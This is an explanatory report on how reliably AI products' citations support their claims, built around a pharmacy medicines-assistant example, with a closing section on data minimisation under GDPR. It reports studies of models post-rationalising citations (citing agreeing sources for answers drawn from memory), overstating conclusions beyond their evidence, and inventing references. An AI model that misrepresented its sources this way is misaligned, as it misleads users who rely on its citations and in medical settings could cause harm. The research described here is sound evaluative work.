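Citing afterwards found more of the right sources on every set, though the difference was tiny on scientific papers. It lowered correctness by much only on FEVER. The FEVER figures are odd because correctness is 94%, but it couldn't be higher than about 43% if recall were as low as the 27% coverage. The two measures must therefore count citations differently, which makes the size of the trade-off less believable than its direction.

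Two experts also judged samples of the answers. They found proper support for every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during generation. But 37% of the first group and 41% of the second contained a citation that was invented or missing from the reference list, so neither approach was fit to use unchecked. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses, and during generation where each claim needs strict verification.

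Gao and colleagues had found nearly the opposite two years earlier. They had ChatGPT answer from memory, and a program then attached the closest passage to each statement. The answers were almost as accurate as when ChatGPT had the passages and cited them as it wrote, but the citations fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6%. The findings probably differ because ChatGPT had no documents while it was answering, whereas the best after-the-fact method in Saxena and colleagues' newer study retrieves evidence first and verifies the citations it adds. That study also found that retrieval mattered most. Adding it raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% when the model cited during generation. A deployer should probably improve its search before worrying about the timing of its citations.

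### Interfaces that return exact quotations

A model that writes out its own references can invent one or misquote a real one. Anthropic's *Citations*, the manual for a feature of the Claude models, describes a way to prevent both. The deployer supplies the documents, and the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. As Claude generates an answer, it outputs markers that point to particular sentences. The software turns each marker into a document number, the exact words cited and their location, which is a range of characters in plain text or a range of pages in a PDF.

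Because the software copies the quotation from the document, the model cannot misquote it. Anthropic has guaranteed that these citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, so they cannot refer to a nonexistent leaflet unless the deployer supplied a fake one.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the model interprets the words. Claude could still cite the genuine NHS sentence about adults in support of the dangerous claim "You can take eight tablets". Showing the quotation next to the claim makes such a mistake easier to notice, but only for a customer who reads it closely and knows that her condition matters.

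The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without readable text, so a dosing chart saved as a picture can't be cited. It doesn't guarantee a citation for every fact, and a prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few or none. Anthropic advises developers to check that each value has one. The pharmacy could, however, keep the dose limit and the liver warning together by using the option to supply its own units of text instead of single sentences.

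Checking a reference is much harder when there is no fixed set of documents, for example when a model helps to write a scientific article, because the checker has to work out which paper should be cited. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.1% accuracy for an automatic system on one such test, compared with 69.2% for people.

### Inside a groundedness check

Even a genuine quotation needs a test of whether it supports the claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a typical one, which takes an answer and up to 200 source texts and returns a result in under half a second:

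1. The software splits the answer into claims. In the current version, each sentence counts as one claim. It skips sentences such as "Here is what I found", which contain no fact to check.
2. It tests each claim for entailment, which means that the source text, if true, makes the claim true. Partial entailment isn't enough. "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" fails against a description of the film *Titanic*, although Winslet did star in it.
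3. It combines the results into a support score from 0 to 1, which is roughly the share of claims that passed. An answer with the Brad Pitt sentence and a correct one about the director scores 0.54.
4. It applies a threshold, 0.6 by default, to decide which sources to cite for each claim. The developer decides what overall score an answer needs before a customer can see it.

In simplified form, with e(i) as the best entailment score for claim i and t as the threshold,

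claim i passes if e(i) ≥ t

support score = claims that pass ÷ claims checked

The averaging in the last line is a problem for medical answers. If nine claims out of ten pass, the answer scores 0.9, even if the claim that fails is the maximum dose. Google's check can also return a score for each claim, and the pharmacy should use those scores to require every sentence about a dose to pass.

An answer can score well even if one of its links is wrong. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" is linked to a text that mentions only the sinking of the ship in 1912. Another of the supplied texts does give the release date, so the answer's score of 0.99 is justified. The wrong link may just be a mistake in the manual.

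Automatic checks have particular trouble with partial support. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of them on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had graded as full, partial or no support. No check was best on every measure, and even the best ones had difficulty identifying partial support. In one example, a source confirmed that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but not where the island is, and three checks gave inconsistent scores. These checks are now old, and the only general-purpose language model among them was GPT-3.5. Partial support still matters, though, because in much bad medical advice the source supports the number but not its use for the patient in question.

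Microsoft offers a similar check with a fast mode that returns only a yes or no, a slower mode that also returns an explanation, and a setting that adjusts the check to medical terms.

No check of this kind can show whether the source is right, current or complete. ALCE, for instance, tests many answers against a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so an answer that has been wrong since 2019 can still pass. Incomplete sources are probably the bigger problem for the pharmacy. If its search returns the eight-tablet limit but misses the passage about liver conditions, the check compares the answer only with the limit, and the answer passes.

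### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for judging the citations in an answer:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

Liu and colleagues require support for nearly every statement, exempting only a few kinds, such as questions to the user and a chatbot's remarks about itself. A citation counts if it supports the whole statement. A citation that supports only part of the statement counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

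Suppose the medicines assistant gives a five-sentence answer and can cite the NHS page, HSE's guidance and the pharmacy's own delivery page. The answer is made up, and the example assumes that HSE's guidance doesn't mention food.

| Statement | What its citations support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults can take up to eight 500mg tablets in 24 hours." | NHS: everything | Yes | 1 of 1 |
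| "People under 50kg may need a lower dose." | NHS: everything. Delivery page: nothing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "You can take the tablets with or without food, but the limit with decompensated cirrhosis is 1 gram twice a day." | NHS: the part about food. HSE: the part about cirrhosis | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "People with a kidney condition can take up to six tablets a day." | NHS: a warning about kidney conditions, but no such limit | No | 0 of 1 |
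| "Paracetamol may not suit people with a liver condition." | No citation | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Citation precision is 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%.

Of the two failures in the recall figure, the sentence about liver conditions is true and only lacks a link, but the limit for kidney conditions is made up and could hurt someone. Adding an NHS link to the liver sentence would raise recall to 80% and precision to 71% without making the answer any safer. A deployer who reads only the scores would think the product had improved a lot.

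Both measures are needed because each is easy to inflate alone. An answer that cited every available source after each sentence would have very high recall but very low precision. Gao and colleagues found that copying out the top search result and citing it gets almost perfect scores on both, so they also measure accuracy and fluency.

Applying these definitions by hand is slow, so ALCE uses an entailment model. The model first tests whether all the passages cited for a statement, joined together, entail it. It then marks a citation as irrelevant if the cited passage can't support the statement alone and the remaining passages still can. In the example, this rule removes the citation to the delivery page and keeps the citations for both halves of the cirrhosis sentence.

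The rule can penalise useful citations. *ALiiCE* (2024) discusses a sentence that makes two claims, where one citation supports both and another supports only one. Scoring by sentence treats the narrower citation as redundant, although it is a reasonable source for its own claim. *ALiiCE* instead splits sentences into single claims before scoring them. It also points out that several joined passages may be too long for the entailment model, which can then miss the evidence. This could easily happen with a medical answer that cites long guidelines.

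### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can pass every test so far even if the model never relied on the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped to cause the claim. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The answer and citation look the same either way, so readers cannot tell from them whether the model used the source.

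Their experiment used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real search questions from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, typically about four tokens, and added it to the end of a different document. They asked the question again and recorded whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

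The model often cited a document after researchers added the answer to it. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, the model cited the Nixon passage as well as its two original sources. The model cited altered documents from unrelated searches in 12% of cases, compared with 57% for documents it had rated as relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

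The paper's summary reports this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", a broader claim than the experiment supports. The test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, and ordinary documents don't have planted phrases. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the cases because the original phrase didn't appear in the new answer. When they gave the model only the altered document, it still produced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, so the planted words may sometimes have worked as a hint to the answer.

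Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with the result when they planted nothing. The planted words moved the citation in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Their format allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one. Command R+ cites three documents per statement on average and could add another, which may explain part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model might be right to cite the altered passage, since it was told to answer from the passages and that passage does contain the planted words.

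The study also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. This is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on the citations.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce citations and found that these parts rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in the answer and the passage.

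### When the source changes and the answer does not

If the source supports the claim, whether the model used that source or answered from memory matters little to a reader who only wants to verify a fact. It matters a great deal when the source changes. If the NHS lowered its limit, a model that answers from memory could keep giving the old one and cite the updated page for it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models took their answers from the retrieved passages or from memory. They chose a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. A model that then gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate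 rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims that came from memory still carried a citation.

The rates depend on how the researchers made the change. The largest Qwen model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the dates were two to five years off, which is closer to a real update, and 17.6% of the time when they were more than a century off. An early version of the test left the true value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates. The figures don't transfer to a large commercial model and are weak evidence about medicine. But even a 1% chance of citing a new leaflet for an old dose would be too high for the pharmacy.

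Groundedness checks failed to catch this in the experiment, even though the cited passage now contradicts the claim. Four entailment models did no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, yet the main check gave them higher average scores than the other claims, so it seems to have missed the changed numbers.

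Thirty-five claims is a small sample, but a check that misses a changed year may well miss a changed dose. The pharmacy should therefore add a much simpler test that checks whether every number and unit in the answer appears in the cited passage. This test would wrongly flag some correct conversions, such as "4 grams" for eight 500mg tablets, but a programmer could make it accept the common ones.

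Detecting answers from memory directly is harder. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, and even then at most 45% of the flags were correct. Whether that is good enough depends on the costs. If missing a real case costs c times as much as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only if

precision > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a false alarm and a missed error are equally harmful, more than half of the detector's flags must be correct for it to be useful. If a missed error is five times as harmful, the threshold falls to one in six, so a weak detector could still be useful for checking medicine doses. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which the leading commercial models don't provide.

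### When the support is missing

When the search finds nothing useful or a claim fails the check, a product can try to repair the answer before giving up. In Gao and colleagues' tests, generating four answers and keeping the one with the best citation recall raised the share of fully supported statements from 73.6% to 84.8% but didn't improve accuracy. These checks measure whether the cited sources support each statement, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

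Other repairs edit the answer. *VeriCite* (2025) tests each statement of a draft for entailment and discards those that fail. A correction feature from Microsoft marks the unsupported words and rewrites them. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* describes the benefit as better agreement with the documents rather than an absolute improvement. Such agreement could be harmful if the product retrieved only the NHS page. Discarding the customer's correct 2-gram limit could leave her with only the standard adult limit, and rewriting it to match the page could change 2 grams to 4. For a claim about a dose, stopping the whole answer is safer than either edit.

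If repair fails, the product can abstain, answer with a warning, or answer without a citation. How often a model abstains depends on more than the evidence. Khan and Bhuyan told four models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. Given identical passages for one set of questions, the models abstained between 33% and 52% of the time, although all four came from the same original model. The model that abstained most had learned to search repeatedly, and the researchers suspect that it would normally have searched again. It is sensible for any product to search again before it abstains, especially if redaction has removed a detail the first search needed.

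Declining to answer is less of a drawback if the user still gets something useful. Liu and colleagues tested four search engines in 2023 and found that NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of queries, while the others declined fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI displayed its answers on an ordinary page of search results, so its users still had links to follow. The pharmacy can offer something better than links by referring users to its pharmacists.

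An answer with a warning suits questions where a mistake would do little harm and the user can easily check, such as whether the tablets come in a smaller pack. It doesn't suit questions about doses, because a customer who reads "I couldn't find a source for this, but the limit is probably 3 grams" still has only one number to act on.

If the model relied on memory, answering without a citation is at least honest. Wallat and colleagues argue that such claims should carry no citation, or should list "model memory" as the source. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, even an obvious one such as "the Pope is Catholic". A company that adopts their standard as a target will lose points for each uncited claim, even when the model honestly relied on memory. The easiest way to raise the score is to cite any passage that agrees with the claim, which is again post-rationalisation.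 For the medicines assistant, a sensible rule would be to allow uncited sentences for greetings and opening hours, and to send the pharmacist any question about a dose that it can't answer from a source.

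## How often cited sources support what AI products say

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its ordinary search results, appear to disagree badly about how well the sources they link to support them. In November, Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources. In an analysis for the New York Times earlier that year, the start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches. Readers could not verify 56% of the correct answers through the links, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

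### From statements to whole answers

Most of the gap probably comes from what the audits counted. Petrova's figure is for single claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. Search Engine Land explains that an answer was "ungrounded" if the linked sources didn't fully support it, so one unsupported detail could be enough to make an answer ungrounded.

If each statement has the same probability p of having support, and the statements are independent, then for an answer with n statements

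probability that the sources support all of it = p^n

If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, the sources fully support a 20-statement answer only about 36% of the time. If one claim in nine is unsupported, a seven-claim answer has full support 44% of the time. The same share of correct answers passed Oumi's test. The match is partly luck, because the audits used different questions and standards, but the one-in-nine rate and Oumi's 44% could both be true of the same product.

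| Statements with support | Full support, 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 89% (one in nine lacks it) | 55% | 31% | 9% |

For 95% of 20-statement answers to have full support, no more than about one statement in 390 could lack it.

Statements are rarely independent in practice. A product with 95% support per statement could have full support for 95% of its answers if the unsupported statements all fell in the other 5%, or for none of them if every 20-statement answer contained exactly one. Errors probably cluster somewhat, because one misread page can spoil several sentences, so the formula is likely to slightly understate the share of fully supported answers. A buyer who is given only the per-statement figure can't work out how many customers will get a faulty answer.

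Oumi's audit also measured accuracy separately from source support. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their cited sources also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google says the study has "serious holes", and the audit's questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that probably differ from most people's searches.

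### Research agents that overstate their sources

A research agent searches the web repeatedly and produces a long report with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for smoothing, their term for conclusions stronger than the evidence behind them. Their October audit covered seven systems and four sets of research questions.

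A program extracts a report's main conclusions. For each one, a model searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches the same documents for limits, conditions and contradictions. The program sorts what they find by topic, and a judging model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

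On the largest set of questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for the related model Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, which scored 4 or 5, were much rarer, at 2% for Sol and 35% for Gemini. The judge may be too harsh. Two people scored 73 claims without knowing which system had produced them, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two people also often disagreed with each other. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but the gap between Sol and Gemini is too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

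A common error was to state a result without the conditions it depends on. The pharmacy's eight-tablet answer has the same error.

A likely cause is that the agents open few of the documents they cite. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet that short could easily leave out the NHS page's liver warning.

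Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. The share of materially misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The text alone or the instructions alone helped much less. Deployers can make both changes without a better model.

### A working link, a relevant page and a supported fact

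Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models in May on 130 research questions. Their program pairs each sentence of a report with the web page it cites, fetches the page and applies three tests:

1. Does the link work? The program checks whether the address returns readable content. Deleted pages, paywalls and timeouts all count as failures.
2. Is the content relevant? A judging model decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
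3. Does the page support the fact? A judging model compares names, numbers, dates and other assertions with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them, doesn't mention them or leaves the matter uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Content relevant | Fact supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
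| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Results on the first two tests are almost no guide to results on the third. GPT-5.4 had the best links in the study, but its sources supported fewer than half of the facts. A reader who only checked that each link opened a respectable page on the right subject would approve nearly all of its citations. Newer models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

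The scores on the third test are probably too low. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not be meant to support. It also checks each cited page separately, so the pharmacy's sentence that cites the NHS on food and HSE on cirrhosis could fail twice, although the two pages together support all of it.

Other audits give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. Citation accuracy in those results ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a test built from 100 real tasks on the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in both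 the models they cover and their rules for what counts as support, so a percentage means little without those rules.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. With two tool calls (searches or page visits), the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's facts and 80% of Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, they supported 17% and 58%. The average fall is 42 percentage points, reported in the paper as "42%". The shares of links that worked and sources that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout.

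The researchers suspect that models lose track of which page said what as pages accumulate. This is consistent with the finding that reading full documents helped Luna and Sonnet 5, because those models got more text from pages they had already chosen, whereas a higher search limit brings in more pages. Both results favour reading a few sources properly, which is easy for a medicines assistant with a short list of approved pages.

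### References that do not exist

Products that produce academic references may cite work that does not exist, and demanding citations can make this worse. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot generate 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. A program then looked up the references in three scholarly databases. Documents generated under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported conceptual claims.

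Thirty-six documents is an average of nine per system, with fewer still for each combination of system and instruction, so one odd document could shift a result noticeably. References in the same document also aren't independent evidence. The study can suggest that the trade-off exists, but can't measure its size, rank the four systems, or show that the same thing happens with medical advice from a fixed set of pages. The trade-off is at least plausible, because a model told to supply ten references when it has found six can reach ten by inventing four. Deployers should therefore avoid setting a minimum number of references.

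Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a dataset from February, classify false references by which part is wrong:

- The title may have one technical term swapped for another, be a fluent paraphrase of a real title, or be an invention that suits the field.
- The list of authors may have names added, missing, altered or made up entirely.
- The journal, year or identifying number may be wrong, or the number may belong to another paper.
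- Several of these parts may be wrong at once.

The dataset has 467 false references from real manuscripts and 2,500 that the researchers made by altering genuine references. The altered references include 1,000 with title errors, 1,000 with author errors and 500 with errors in other details. The researchers chose how many of each error to create, so these counts don't show which errors are most common in practice.

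The severity of a citation error matters more to a reader than which part is wrong, because a quick search can often correct a wrong year but can't find a paper that doesn't exist. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) classifies an error as minor if the intended paper exists but some details are wrong, and as major if no matching paper exists.

Automatic detectors of false references also make many mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts (48%), but none of the 3,586 genuine ones in the artificial set. Their own system wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine references from real manuscripts and caught 95% of the false ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) traces some such errors to software that loses a space when extracting text from a PDF, which can make a genuine identifier look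 invented. These extraction errors may have inflated some published rates of invented references.

### Medicine, news and law

Researchers have studied medical answers more than most, though many of the newer studies check only whether a reference is accurate. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared references in answers about orthopaedic guidelines with PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found 49.34% fully correct. The study describes this as an upper bound on reliability, because a fully accurate reference may still not support the medical claim. However, a typing error counted the same as a serious mistake, so some of the failed references would still lead a doctor to the right paper. One medical student graded each answer.

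In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information, four of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT-5 in its ordinary mode, gave no references until asked. All nine gave them on request. This is progress on an old complaint, but given Davis and Mahmoud's result, the references still need checking.

SourceCheckup, an older project, tested whether the medical sources that models cited supported the claims in their answers. It split each answer into statements, fetched the cited pages and had GPT-4 judge the support. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described an early version that covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. GPT-4's judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

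The version published in *Nature Communications* had about 58,000 pairs, and three US doctors rated 400 of them as a check, according to the trade site Everything PR. The models are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting finding, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises it, is that valid links did not ensure full support, even for models that retrieved documents before answering.

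The same article distinguishes three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and intentions. The source for the general eight-tablet limit exists and supports the claim, but it does not suit a customer with cirrhosis. None of the audits above measures suitability directly, although the test for smoothing comes close because it searches the cited documents for conditions that the answer left out.

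Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news articles. There is less evidence on legal answers. The DRACO test includes legal tasks and gives its heaviest penalties to errors in medicine and law. These penalties reflect how much a mistake could harm a client or patient, and don't by themselves show that models make more mistakes in those fields.

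### How often readers open a source

A citation can only help readers who open it, and few do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview, and ended their browsing session there in 26%, compared with 16%.

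The study counted clicks only on the first three sources in each Overview, so the true figure may be slightly higher. The study can't prove that Overviews cause people to click less, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for query length, query type and individual habits.

People describe their own habits more favourably. One in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. This figure counts people rather than visits, so it may include people who click only once a month.

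People don't check references much more often when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. The sample is too small to compare the chatbots, but the low rate of checking is consistent with the larger studies.

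*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people in which participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. But 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

Readers have an understandable reason not to check cited sources, since most people use these products to avoid that work. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and Gemini 7.3. At two minutes per source, checking a typical ChatGPT answer would take about half an hour.

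### Citations and unearned trust

Citations would do little harm if unchecked ones left readers as sceptical as before. Two experiments suggest that they don't.

Ding and colleagues had participants ask their own questions and rate their trust in the answers. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. The citations linked either to relevant web pages or to random ones taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though participants trusted them less than relevant ones.

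Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 people saw real text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references had as much effect as valid ones. Validity may have mattered only in the smaller experiment because a random page about someone else's question looks wrong at a glance, whereas a broken or invented reference can look right until somebody opens it.

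References didn't significantly raise trust in answers about vaccine schedules or healthcare, so their effect on trust may be weaker for medical questions. They led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they prompt some checking.

People who checked citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted the answers less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or what they found may have given them doubts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose whether to check. If the first explanation is right, readers check the answers that look suspicious and are least likely to catch fluent, confident mistakes.

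### The case for citing anyway

Together, these results are a fairly strong reason not to treat citations as protection for the reader. Many citations do not support the claim they are attached to, and most readers never open them. Citations can also raise trust whether or not they are valid, so a wrong answer with a link could do more harm than the same answer without one.

The main reply is that citations make errors easier to find, because an uncited error often leaves nothing to check. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers, gives this reply some support, since its search was possible only because the papers included references. A program checked 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Reviewers confirmed 91% of a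 sample of the program's flags, but the audit couldn't measure how many fabrications the program missed.

But a published paper has many readers, and a chatbot's answer usually has one. Suppose 1% of readers open the relevant source and half of those notice the error. Each reader then has a 0.5% chance of finding it. If 1,000 people read the same page, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

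1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 99%

It stays at 0.5% for a private answer to one customer. A reader who finds the error protects other people only by reporting it.

Checking a cited source also doesn't reveal every error. The customer with cirrhosis who opens the NHS page to confirm the eight-tablet limit will find it there and may trust it more, although it may be too high for someone with their condition.

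Citations are much more useful to the company than to the individual customer. The company could have a pharmacist compare each claim in 200 answers a week with its linked passage. If 5% of the answers had a bad citation, she would expect to find about ten, and fixing the cause could protect every later customer. Without links, she would have to research each claim from scratch and would check far fewer answers.

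The same reasoning affects how a deployer should read Davis and Mahmoud's trade-off. A program can check in seconds whether a reference exists, but checking a vague claim with no reference takes an expert. Strict citation demands may therefore be worthwhile, despite producing more false references, if the product checks every reference before showing the answer. If it doesn't, it replaces claims a careful reader might have doubted with claims that look verified.

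## How personal data is kept out of prompts, retrieval and answers

Data minimisation covers whether a pharmacy's AI assistant needs a customer's full name and date of birth to answer her question. Harm filters and citation checks do not test this. In the EU, Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

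### What counts as necessary

Whether personal data is necessary depends on the purpose and the alternatives. A pharmacist doesn't need a customer's name to tell her the maximum dose of a medicine, but does need it to ring her back. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) explains in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* that using more data isn't necessary if a company could get the same result with less. There is no numerical limit, so even one item can be too much, and a very large dataset can be lawful if every part of it serves the purpose. The French regulator, CNIL, rejected a drug company's request to use the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a prostate cancer research project, when most of those patients did not have the disease.

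When a law limits data to what a company's stated purpose requires, the company can collect more by stating a broader purpose. CIPL lists 16 US states whose laws limit data to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a business has disclosed. Maryland's law instead limits it to what is necessary to provide the specific product or service the consumer requested. A pharmacy in Texas might justify collecting birthdays by disclosing that it sends birthday offers. In Maryland, collecting the birthday of a customer who only asked about paracetamol would be much harder to defend.

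### The dispute over a flexible reading

CIPL wants regulators to apply the rule flexibly to AI. It argues that developers often can't know in advance which data will be useful, that a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and that removing data can make a system less accurate or less fair. It would also allow longer retention and some reuse of data for socially valuable purposes. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and its funders include the firm and more than 85 member companies, many of which would presumably benefit from this flexibility.

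Some data protection authorities are stricter, according to CIPL's own summary of their positions. The UK's ICO rejects processing extra data because it might be useful later. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, allows personal data only where no suitable alternative, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would achieve the same goal. But CNIL accepts large training datasets and long retention if the developer can justify them, and the authorities in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein say that minimisation does not require using less data.

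CIPL's argument is strongest on bias, because a company can hardly check whether its recruitment software disadvantages women without data on the applicants' sex. The argument is weaker for data that might become valuable later, because CIPL itself defines necessary data as essential, "not merely useful". Most of the dispute is about training. In *Thought for the week*, the data protection lawyer Hengesbaugh expects regulators to demand more minimisation from companies that train models on scraped web pages. CIPL accepts that products already in use typically need less data. Under either reading, a company would therefore keep the customer's name out of a question about paracetamol.

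EU law on personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under one amendment, data would not necessarily have been personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, which includes replacing names with codes.

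Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its position. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

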